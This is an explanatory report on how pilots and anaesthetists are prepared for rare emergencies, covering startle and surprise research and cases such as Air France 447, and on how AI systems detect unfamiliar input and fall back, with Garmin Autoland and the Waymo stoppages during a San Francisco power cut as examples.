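# How professionals are prepared for rare emergencies, and whether AI can be prepared the same way

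## Why rare emergencies are hard to prepare for

Pilots, anaesthetists and nuclear reactor operators all train for emergencies that many of them will never experience. They rehearse in simulators, memorise a few urgent actions, keep checklists within reach, study other people's accidents and return periodically for more practice and testing. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. A self-driving car or a software agent spends nearly all its time on ordinary work, and much of the harm it could do would come from the few occasions when something goes badly wrong.

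The emergencies in this report are rare for each professional but regular for the profession, so a profession can know a great deal about an event that most of its members have never experienced. Most airline pilots will go a decade without an engine failure, yet on most days a crew somewhere in the world has to deal with one. Surgical crises such as cardiac arrest, when the anaesthetised patient's heart stops pumping blood, are fairly common in a large hospital but rare for each clinician who works there. That made them a natural subject for *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and Wong, 2013).

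### The exposure arithmetic

Suppose an event has probability p on any one flight, and that flights are independent of one another. The chance of getting through one flight without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n flights is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ever meeting the event is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, this is approximately 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of events over n flights. A pilot who can expect one event per career on average still has a 37% chance of never meeting one. The pilot would need about 3/p flights to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

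Engine failures are usually measured by in-flight shutdowns, which include engines that stop by themselves and engines that the crew has to stop. GE Aerospace gives a rate of one per 333,333 engine-hours for two versions of the CFM56, an engine used on many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. An aeroplane with two of these engines would average six shutdowns per million flight-hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures for the world's commercial jets in 2025, or an average of 2.37 hours per flight. The chance of a shutdown on a flight of that length is about 1 in 70,000. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours, a round figure for a long career, makes about 8,450 such flights and has an 11% chance of ever having an engine shut down. It would take about 25 such careers to reach a 95% chance of at least one shutdown.

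If every jet in the industry had two engines of that reliability, there would be about 470 engine shutdowns a year. On an average day, with about 90,700 flights, the chance of at least one shutdown would be 72%.

GE has an interest in a low figure, so the calculation should also be tried with a higher one. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, limits engine shutdown rates for aeroplanes that fly long routes far from an airport. For approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, the limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and the manufacturer must list corrective actions unless the rate is 0.02 or less.

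| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance on one flight | Chance in a 20,000-hour career | Shutdowns a year, whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (reliable modern engine) | 1 in 70,000 | 11% | 470 |
| 0.02 (lower regulatory threshold) | 1 in 10,600 | 55% | 3,100 |
| 0.05 (regulatory ceiling) | 1 in 4,200 | 86% | 7,800 |

So the common remark that a pilot will probably never lose an engine holds for the best engines but not for merely acceptable ones. A retired TWA pilot, writing for the American pilots' association AOPA, reported logging 53,322 jet-engine hours at the airline without a failure. (An hour in a three-engine aeroplane counts as three engine-hours.) At the lowest failure rate in the table, 85% of careers with that many engine-hours would have no engine failures, compared with 7% at the highest rate.

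How rare an event is also depends on what counts as one. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, found one engine-related incident per 20,000 flight-hours, or about one per career, but 98% of these carried little or no risk of an accident. Accidents of all kinds are far rarer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025. At that rate, the pilot with 8,450 flights would have roughly a 1% chance of being in one.

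The same calculation underestimates how often anaesthetists encounter a cardiac arrest. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP7 report on perioperative cardiac arrest* (2023) covers 881 arrests in a year's 2.71 million UK anaesthetics, about 1 in 3,000. *NAP7 Individual Anaesthetists' Baseline Survey* (Kursumovic, Cook and colleagues) puts the workforce at 15,071, or 180 cases each per year. At that rate, an anaesthetist would have an 11% chance of an arrest in any two years and an 83% chance in thirty. Yet 46% of those who answered the survey had managed or assisted at one in the previous two years. Part of the gap must be because nearby colleagues come to help. In the survey, 4,806 respondents recalled at least one arrest, over a period in which, at the audit's rate, the country would have had about 1,760. The risk also varies by patient and specialty. The Royal College of Anaesthetists'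 *At the Heart of the Matter* puts it below 1 in 10,000 for healthier patients having planned surgery and reports that it is highest in specialties such as cardiac surgery, so some anaesthetists will see several arrests and others none.

Cardiac arrest in general is not very rare for a British anaesthetist (85% of respondents had attended one at some point), but any particular kind of arrest is rare. The Royal College of Anaesthetists lists major haemorrhage as the most common cause, at 17% of arrests, followed by an abnormally slow heart rhythm at 9.4% and a failing blood supply to the heart muscle at 7.3%. Even the third of these occurs only about once in 42,000 anaesthetics. An anaesthetist with 180 cases a year has a 12% chance of encountering it in thirty years, which is similar to the pilot's chance of an engine failure.

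### Fewer failures, less experience

According to Sallee and Gibbons (1998), in *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response*, most pilots in the days of piston engines and early jets could expect several engine failures in a career, and they often talked about them. By the late 1990s, many pilots would never experience one. They also became captains sooner, after perhaps three to six years at the major carriers instead of fifteen to twenty, and fewer of them came from the military, where they would have seen more go wrong.

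Sallee and Gibbons led an industry group that studied accidents in which a crew mishandled an engine fault that should have been manageable. The rate of such accidents per departure had hardly changed for years, although engines were failing much less often. The group inferred that crews had become more likely to respond badly to any given fault, but the faults that remained may have been harder to handle. Later evidence supports the group's inference. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021) attributes the largest share of the most severe engine-related events from 2001 to 2012 to crews, who either operated a working engine wrongly or had difficulty recognising a malfunction. According to SKYbrary's *Airplane Turbofan Engine Operation and Malfunctions*, a guide for flight crews, many crews felt unprepared to diagnose the faults they met because faults were rare and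 simulators could reproduce them only to a limited extent.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

Inexperience matters because people control their actions differently in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators, distinguished three levels of behaviour in a 1983 paper. Safety researchers still use these levels, and Sallee and Gibbons define them for pilots.

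At the skill-based level, a pilot performs a very familiar task almost automatically. Errors here are slips, where the pilot does the right thing incorrectly, and lapses, where the pilot forgets an action or is distracted from it. At the rule-based level, the pilot recognises a situation and applies a procedure from memory or a checklist. The typical error is to misclassify the situation and so apply the wrong rule. At the knowledge-based level, the situation is new and has no procedure, so the pilot has to settle on a goal, work out what is happening from an understanding of the aircraft, and devise a response. This can fail because the goal is wrong, the pilot knows too little, or the problem is more than a person can hold in mind at once.

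As people gain expertise, their work moves from the third level towards the first, though a single task can involve all three. A pilot may diagnose an unfamiliar fault by reasoning, choose a procedure by rule and carry it out by practised skill.

An emergency can reverse this process. During take-off, the pilot guides the aeroplane down the runway by skill. Once the aeroplane passes the decision speed, which pilots call V1, the rule is to continue the take-off, because it may be too late to stop on the runway. But a compressor surge, a breakdown of the airflow inside an engine, sounds like a shotgun fired ten feet away when it happens at high power, and it can shake the whole aeroplane. Crews testified that it was unlike anything they had heard or seen, and they wrongly concluded that the aeroplane could not fly. At least one captain took the noise for a bomb and abandoned the take-off after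 V1. These pilots knew the rule but did not recognise that it covered their situation, so they had to reason out what to do, in circumstances where crews often decide and act within two seconds.

The group's classification of errors is consistent with this. Knowledge-based error, alone or with another kind, appears in 43% of the classifications across 79 accidents and incidents with turbofan aircraft, and in 62% of the classifications for accidents alone. This difference is only modest evidence, because just 34 of the events were accidents and the analysts knew how each event had ended when they classified it.

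Much training is meant to keep people from having to work at the third level. They repeat a response until it becomes a skill, and checklists give them rules to follow for problems they would otherwise have to work out themselves.

### The long tail

Rare emergencies are hard to prepare for partly because they often have a long tail of very many kinds of situation, which are each rare but together are not. The relative frequencies in the FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009) give an idea of this pattern. For every 100 times an engine swallows a bird or other object, there are about 50 flameouts, 38 compressor stalls, 0.3 seizures and 0.01 cases in which the engine comes off the aeroplane. An engine came off a cargo jet at Louisville in November 2025, and Boeing records 14 deaths in the accident.

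Trainers have to choose from this range. The 2009 document lists 49 combinations of malfunction and phase of flight. Seven of them accounted for 54 of the 79 recorded accidents and incidents, and another 17 accounted for a smaller share. The document gives the seven priority in the simulator because time there is limited. Existing practice was a poor guide to which failures to choose, since one of those instructors used most, a flameout at V1, almost never occurs in service. *Pilot training review* (Fletcher, 2017), a study for the UK regulator, concluded that training for every eventuality in a modern cockpit is becoming impossible, and described a shift towards general competences that should help pilots adapt to whatever happens.

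The exposure formula also gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind never seen before. If situation i has probability p_i, the chance that it never appears in n cases is (1 − p_i)^n. The chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is therefore the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of trouble, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given case, so that together they occur once in 1,000 cases. After a million cases, about 370 of these kinds would still not have appeared, and about one case in 2,700 would involve one of them.

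### How an AI system becomes competent

This calculation applies to machines as well as people, because most current AI systems learn from examples. They are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, developers have the network predict parts of an enormous body of data from other parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, predicts the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable next time.

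Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or recordings of skilled driving. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the result. Training then makes the rewarded actions more likely. A developer or user can also supply instructions, manuals or other documents along with the task. This does not change the model's parameters, so the documents influence the model only while they remain in its input.

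Language models' behavior loosely resembles Rasmussen's levels. A trained response is like the skill-based level, a procedure supplied at the time of use is like the rule-based level, and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer is like the knowledge-based level. The comparison is limited, since one network does all three and an observer may be unable to tell which it is doing.

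Ordinary training does little to prepare a model for rare cases. Pretraining and fine-tuning reduce the average error across all examples, so a situation that makes up one example in 70,000 has very little effect on the result. Reinforcement learning can reward a good response to an engine failure only if an engine fails during practice. A model can be exposed to more rare events than a single pilot, because developers can train it on records of flights from across the industry. That helps only with events that somebody recorded and included in the training data.

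Even a complete record would not solve the problem of distribution shift, a difference between the situations developers trained a system on and those it meets in use. More data from the same source would eventually include the rare cases in the long tail, but it would not help a self-driving car that was trained on dry streets and then put into service in a city with snow. People face the same problem. A pilot who has practised engine failure only as a quiet loss of thrust has not been trained for the bang of an engine surge, even though engine failure was on the syllabus.

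Preparation has to begin with the first seconds of an emergency, when a person may be startled or surprised and a machine has to detect that something is wrong. It then covers simulator practice, checklists and memorised actions, understanding of the system, lessons from other people's accidents, refresher training and testing.

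## Startle and surprise in real emergencies

When an engine surges during take-off, the bang can make the pilot flinch, and the pilot then has to work out what caused it. Crews often call both reactions "startle", but researchers separate them because they have different causes and may need different training.

Startle is the fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus. *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019) reports that it begins within 10 to 20 milliseconds. People blink, tense their face and neck, and stop what they were doing. The arousal subsides if they see no danger, but if they do, it can grow into a longer stress response with a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing. Surprise is the reaction to events that do not fit what a person expected, and it makes them search for a new explanation. It is slower than startle and can happen without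 a loud noise. Lightning can startle a crew who expected it in a thunderstorm, while baffling autopilot behavior can surprise them without making anyone jump.

Most surprises in the cockpit do no harm. Chen (2025), in *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, cites a survey of 200 airline pilots who reported being surprised by automation about three times a year on average. Only 1% of the 180 cases led to damage. Pilots also report surprise far more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* gives counts of 902 for surprise and 134 for startle in pilots' reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1994 to 2013. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so pilots probably often wrote "startle" when they meant surprise.

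### From event to action

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier psychological theories into a model of startle and surprise. The model starts with a continuous loop in which a pilot perceives something, judges what it means, acts, and perceives the result. Throughout, the pilot uses a "frame", a mental account of the situation built from experience, to link separate observations and anticipate what should happen next.

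An emergency begins with an event that interrupts this loop. If the event is intense or looks threatening, a quick and mostly automatic judgement triggers startle. The pilot may then act before thinking, or stop acting.

The pilot may then notice that something does not fit the frame, if the mismatch is large enough. People easily miss faint signs of something they think unlikely. On West Caribbean Airways Flight 708 in 2005, the crew did not notice that the aircraft was losing speed and engine power. It went into an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

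Once surprised, the pilot searches for an explanation. The pilot then either decides that the observation was mistaken and keeps the frame, adds detail to the frame, or replaces it. Replacing the frame, which the researchers call reframing, takes the most effort, and people tend to avoid it. The West Caribbean captain decided that the engines had flamed out and kept believing it even though the first officer twice called out a stall.

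People may also interpret an event using whichever frame comes to mind most easily. Near Brisbane in 2013, a Boeing 737 crew accidentally selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft climb, and they disconnected the autopilot. When the aircraft later began to bank because the rudder was still deflected, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

Stress makes it harder to find an explanation for what is happening, because it reduces working memory, draws attention towards whatever is most threatening and makes it difficult to see how pieces of information relate. Failing to find an explanation then causes more stress.

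The last step is action. A pilot with a suitable frame can plan ahead, but one without a frame reacts to each cue separately and cannot easily tell whether an action has worked. A pilot with the wrong frame may act confidently in the wrong direction. On Flash Airlines Flight 604 in 2004, the captain seems to have believed that the aircraft was still turning left. The first officer told him that it was turning right. He replied, "How turning right?", and then rolled it further to the right. (Not all the investigators agreed that disorientation caused this accident.)

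Landman and colleagues chose these accidents because they seemed to fit the model, so the accidents illustrate it but do not test it. The model can be tested, though, because it implies that a pilot will perform a familiar procedure worse when the need for it is unexpected, even if nothing frightening happens.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 did more than any other accident to bring startle into pilot training. The Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The timeline below comes from the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator.

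| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flying pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. The speed on the left display drops from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. The flying pilot raises the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. |
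| 2:10:36 | The left display is correct again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 feet to about 37,000 and lost some 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
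| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying pilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end, with the nose still 16 degrees above the horizon. |

The initial fault was brief, but everyone on board died. The crew did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, although all three pilots had practised it in a simulator. According to his training record, the flying pilot had his session in February 2009, four months before the accident.

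The BEA blamed startle for part of what happened. FlightGlobal quotes its finding that "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the autopilot disconnecting explained the flying pilot's excessive control inputs. A lack of training in delicate handling at high altitude made them worse. The BEA also wrote, in a passage Landman reproduces, that startle "played a major role" in upsetting the flight path and in the two pilots' understanding of the situation.

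However, its detailed analysis of why nobody recognised the stall mostly cites other causes. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, so the crew may not have picked the warning out. They may also have distrusted it after the two brief activations. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the flying pilot's display, was guiding him to fly nose-up. He may have mistaken the shaking and air noise for signs of flying too fast, a danger that pilots hear much more about. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. Its computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a mode without that protection. The other pilot was preoccupied with calling the captain back.

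The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the measured speeds had become invalid, and came back when the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose. The captain had missed the start of the sequence, and the BEA thought the warning's repeated starts and stops added to his confusion.

The timing also suggests that startle explains the beginning of the accident better than the rest. Landman reports experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' control for at least 30 seconds. A disruption of that length would cover the first climb, but the crew did not identify the stall in the nearly four minutes that followed. Stress may well have lasted throughout, but Landman attributes the confusion mainly to a wrong frame, possibly that the aircraft was flying too fast, which stress made harder to replace. Flight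 recorders cannot measure startle, so both explanations are inferred from what the pilots did and said.

The BEA also criticised training exercises because they were repetitive and well known to crews, and so did not test the ability to react to the unexpected. European and US regulators have since added startle and surprise to their requirements or guidance for pilot training.

### Expected and unexpected events in the simulator

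Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested that criticism directly in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They gave eighteen Boeing 747 pilots abnormal events in the form familiar from training and then in forms the pilots did not expect. The pilots handled the familiar versions well but took longer to respond to the unexpected ones, and some pilots took exceptionally long. They also had difficulty recognising unexpected wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and responding to it correctly. The researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

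*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) included such a check. The researchers briefed 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, on a standard procedure for recovering from a stall and had them practise it in a motion simulator. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half the pilots had the expected stall first. The researchers caused the stall with a sudden tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while secretly adjusting the trim to raise the nose.

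In the expected version, the pilots knew they would stall when they crossed a landmark. In the unexpected version, the experimenters told them a new part of the study, on illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the stall, the experimenters asked them to look away from the instruments and rate how sick they felt.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly, stall expected | Pilots who did it correctly, stall unexpected |
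|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before using other controls strongly | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose enough, and avoid stalling again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots did fewer of these things correctly when the stall was unexpected, and none did more. Their average rating of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average rating of startle rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not rise significantly, and their heart rates went up by about 14 beats per minute in both versions. This fits the model's prediction that surprise can impair a practised procedure without unusual stress.

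The pilots also took about four seconds to respond instead of two, but the distraction alone may explain the delay. All of them recovered safely. Many made errors even when they expected the stall, so the short practice had not made them fully proficient. Better-trained pilots might do better. On the other hand, these pilots had practised minutes earlier and knew they were in an experiment, advantages a real crew would not have.

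*Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (Kinney, 2018) also provides evidence against the idea that pilots fail simply because they are too agitated. Kinney tested students and general aviation pilots on expected and unexpected engine failures and stalls. They performed worse in the unexpected events, but those who performed badly were no more aroused than the others. The pilots' eye movements suggested that their attention had narrowed after an unexpected engine failure, and that they had not recognised what was happening in an unexpected stall.

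*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) measured the two reactions separately and got a different result. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a false stall alarm and two uneventful flights. During each scenario they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower clicking implied the pilot had less attention to spare. Afterwards the pilots rated their startle and surprise on separate questionnaires, each scored from 1 to 5.

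Each extra point of startle was associated with a 49-millisecond delay in the clicking task, after adjusting for differences between pilots and scenarios. Each extra point of surprise was associated with a 2-millisecond delay, which was not statistically significant. Neither reaction had a significant effect on accuracy.

These findings are compatible with the stall experiment, because a pilot can have spare attention and still be working from the wrong frame. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to need much reframing. For example, when the main display went black, the pilots were surprised but had a backup display and could see outside. The startle questionnaire also covered fear, anger, stress and frustration, so the 49 milliseconds may partly be an effect of general stress. The demands of flying mattered more than either reaction. The engine failure slowed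 the pilots by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, separately from any effect of startle and surprise.

Flying experience does not reliably protect pilots from the effects of startle and surprise. The more experienced pilots in the 2026 study slowed down less, but Kinney found no significant difference in performance between students, private pilots and commercial pilots. Chen pooled data on 89 airline pilots from four earlier studies and found no effect of flying hours on how much startle, surprise or stress they reported.

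### The responses that designers assume

How quickly pilots recognise a fault matters to aircraft designers as well as trainers. After Air France 447, the BEA stated that designers of a stall warning have to assume it will be intrusive enough to make pilots see that they have misunderstood the situation. They also have to assume that pilots will then believe the warning, remember the procedure and act, all within a few seconds, and that pilots will keep this ability for a whole career, although they are unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times.

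The design of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on similar assumptions. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air activated a flight-control function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement. They would pull back on the control column, relieve the force with the trim switches and, if necessary, carry out a procedure from memory for a stabiliser that moves when it should not. (The stabiliser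 is the small horizontal wing at the tail.)

Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activation with pilots in a simulator, but it had reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that could cause the activation. On the accident flights, that fault also made the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and produced alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Board recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider the combined effect of all the alerts a fault might produce on pilots' recognition and response. It recommended the same for other airliners.

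In terms of Landman's model, the simulator pilots had to explain one anomaly, while the accident crews had to explain several that pointed to different problems. The simulator trials therefore tested whether pilots could perform the response, but not whether they would work out that it was needed.

### Pausing to reassess

If much of the trouble comes from acting on a mistaken understanding of the situation, it might help crews to stop briefly and reassess it. Vlaskamp (2026) reports that major airlines have introduced techniques for this in recent years. These techniques usually begin with a way of calming down, such as a slow breath, and then direct the pilots' attention back to the state of the aircraft. They are meant for any unexpected event, including one nobody has trained for, whereas varied and unpredictable simulator practice covers a narrower range of events.

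Landman tested a four-step checklist called COOL: calm down, observe, outline, lead. The pilot relaxes deliberately, calls out the basic flight readings, describes the problem and makes a plan. Twelve pilots trained with the checklist and twelve without it, and then all flew four startling and surprising scenarios. Those with the checklist were significantly better at planning ahead and making decisions early, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too soon. Pausing for the checklist would not have suited the first seconds of the Air France 447 emergency, when the aircraft needed steady handling, but it might have helped in the minutes that followed.

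In *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect Can Improve Pilot Reactions in Handling Unexpected Situations in a Flight Simulator*, Gillen (2016) gave every other two-pilot crew a briefing and simulator practice in handling startle. All the crews then flew a demanding scenario at either low or high altitude, and the trained crews flew significantly better. Part of their advantage may have come from expecting a startling event, since they had just practised for one.

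An airline's own method did less well. It taught pilots to turn their head slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague, which was supposed to prevent hasty action and help them see the whole situation. Landman evaluated it during the airline's regular simulator training and found that very few pilots used it in the scenario that followed, and most had a low opinion of it. These pilots had received less explanation and practice than those who learned COOL, so it is unclear whether the method itself was at fault.

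The same doubt applies to the better techniques outside the simulator. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, note that simulator evaluations have shown better decision-making, but that pilots' anecdotal feedback suggests they do not use the methods in full on real flights. That feedback does not establish how often pilots skip steps or whether skipping them matters. A crew may reasonably skip the breathing if they already feel calm. But crews have to remember the technique under stress, so they may forget a long one when they need it most.

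Research on cabin crew also gives reason for caution about training that only makes people feel ready. Vlaskamp surveyed 348 European cabin crew, and 79% had been startled or surprised by an event in flight. Those whose training covered startle and surprise felt better prepared than those whose training did not, but they reported just as much stress during the event and just as much lasting anxiety after it.

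## How AI systems notice trouble and fall back

A machine has no startle reflex, but in the first minute of an emergency it still has to detect that the situation is abnormal, choose between continuing and switching to a fallback, and carry out the fallback if it switches. A fallback is a simple action meant to be safe, such as stopping or landing, that a system takes when it cannot continue normal operation.

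### Detecting unfamiliar input

Some trouble is easy to detect because engineers knew in advance what to measure. For example, a sensor reads the cabin pressure, and software compares the reading with a limit. It is harder to detect a scene unlike anything in the training data, because a neural network produces an answer for any input. A network that sorts road signs into 40 types will assign one of those types even to a new sign that the city introduced last week.

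The simplest warning is low confidence. The network's last layer produces a score z_k for each type k, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The detector raises an alarm if the largest probability is below a threshold. But the probabilities have to add up to 1 across the types the network was trained to recognize, so a strange input can still get a high probability for one of them.

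Another approach measures how far an input is from the training data. Just before its last layer, the network represents each input as a long list of numbers called features. The detector can measure how far a new input's features lie from the average for the nearest type, adjusted for how much that type normally varies (the Mahalanobis distance). It can also measure how far they lie from the nearest training examples. According to *CORE* (2026), both measures can fail when the list of features is long. The estimates of normal variation become unreliable, and a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of too many inputs, which makes unfamiliar inputs seem closer to the training data than they are.

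Developers can also train several networks on the same task and check whether they disagree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement between models predicted their performance well on two sets of images that differed from the training data, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. Those figures describe performance on whole datasets, though. On a single image, networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

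These methods can give opposite results. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a test on small photographs altered so that people could no longer recognise the object but the network still named it correctly and confidently. At the strongest alteration, five volunteers answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Two confidence-based detectors missed every altered image, while a Mahalanobis detector caught them all, using a threshold that also flagged 5% of ordinary images. The researchers built these images to expose this weakness, so a confidence-based detector in a car should not be expected to miss every problem on the road, but confidence alone is not a reliable alarm.

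Even a detector that catches every unfamiliar image can be hard to use because of false alarms. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500 false alarms for each real one. A car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. Its designers can make the detector less sensitive, which means it will miss more real cases, or have a person check each alarm before the car acts.

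A threshold that works on familiar data may also fail elsewhere. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an object detector that Oksuz and colleagues trained on one collection of street images and tested on another. Most of its errors were missed objects. Its developers had tuned the thresholds on familiar images, which does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

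### A fallback that lands the aeroplane

Once a system has detected trouble, it must choose a response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a blurred road sign, which may need different handling from a sign the system has never seen. In principle, the system should switch to a fallback when doing so is less likely to end in an accident than continuing. A system in an unfamiliar situation can rarely estimate the risk of continuing well, but its designers can make the comparison in advance for conditions they can specify.

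Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, did this for Emergency Autoland, a system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. According to The Air Current, the inspiration was a 1999 Learjet crash that killed all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The cabin had lost pressure, and the pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before the crash. In such a case c is close to 1, so even an imperfect fallback is worth having. On that reasoning, regulators certified Autoland in 2020 to lower reliability standards than the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three sets of key equipment.

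A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, first brings the aircraft to a lower altitude, and Autoland takes over after that mode has been on for a while.

Autoland then uses the autopilot and automatic throttle to hold the aircraft level, or to climb if high ground is nearby, while it works out a destination and route. It chooses an airport based on factors such as runway dimensions, wind and rain. On the way, a synthetic voice broadcasts the aircraft's position and the emergency by radio. Near the airport, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear, then lands, steers along the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It cannot break off a bad approach and try again.

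Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. More than 1,700 aircraft had the system by then, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m., according to Daleo's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. It carried two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically.

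Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. In a recording quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, it announced "pilot incapacitation" and said it would land in 19 minutes. According to the FAA statement in AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the plane landed at around 2:20 p.m. Nobody needed medical treatment, according to AOPA.

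Both pilots were conscious and could have switched Autoland off. Their company told AIN that they left it on because they were in cloud over mountains, in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not keep some of its functions and switch off the rest. They monitored the system and were ready to take over.

Autoland correctly detected the pressure loss but wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated. The landing succeeded, but the mistake caused some confusion. The controller handled the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, and the pilots could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. The Air Current reports that the flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, and that Garmin is revisiting some of its assumptions. With two capable pilots on board, c is well below 1, which weakens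 the case for accepting lower reliability. A single success is also little evidence of reliability, since a system that failed one time in ten would pass a single trial 90% of the time.

### When a whole fleet falls back

On the same Saturday, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*.

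The cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask for confirmation that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them. Some cars waited for a reply and added to the congestion. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

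A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every ten hours, and that ten helpers each need one minute per request. The helpers receive 100 requests an hour and can answer 600. If a power cut makes every car send a request once an hour, the helpers receive 1,000 an hour and fall behind by 400 every hour. After one hour, a new request has to wait 40 minutes, even though the cars drive no worse than before and each still follows a cautious rule.

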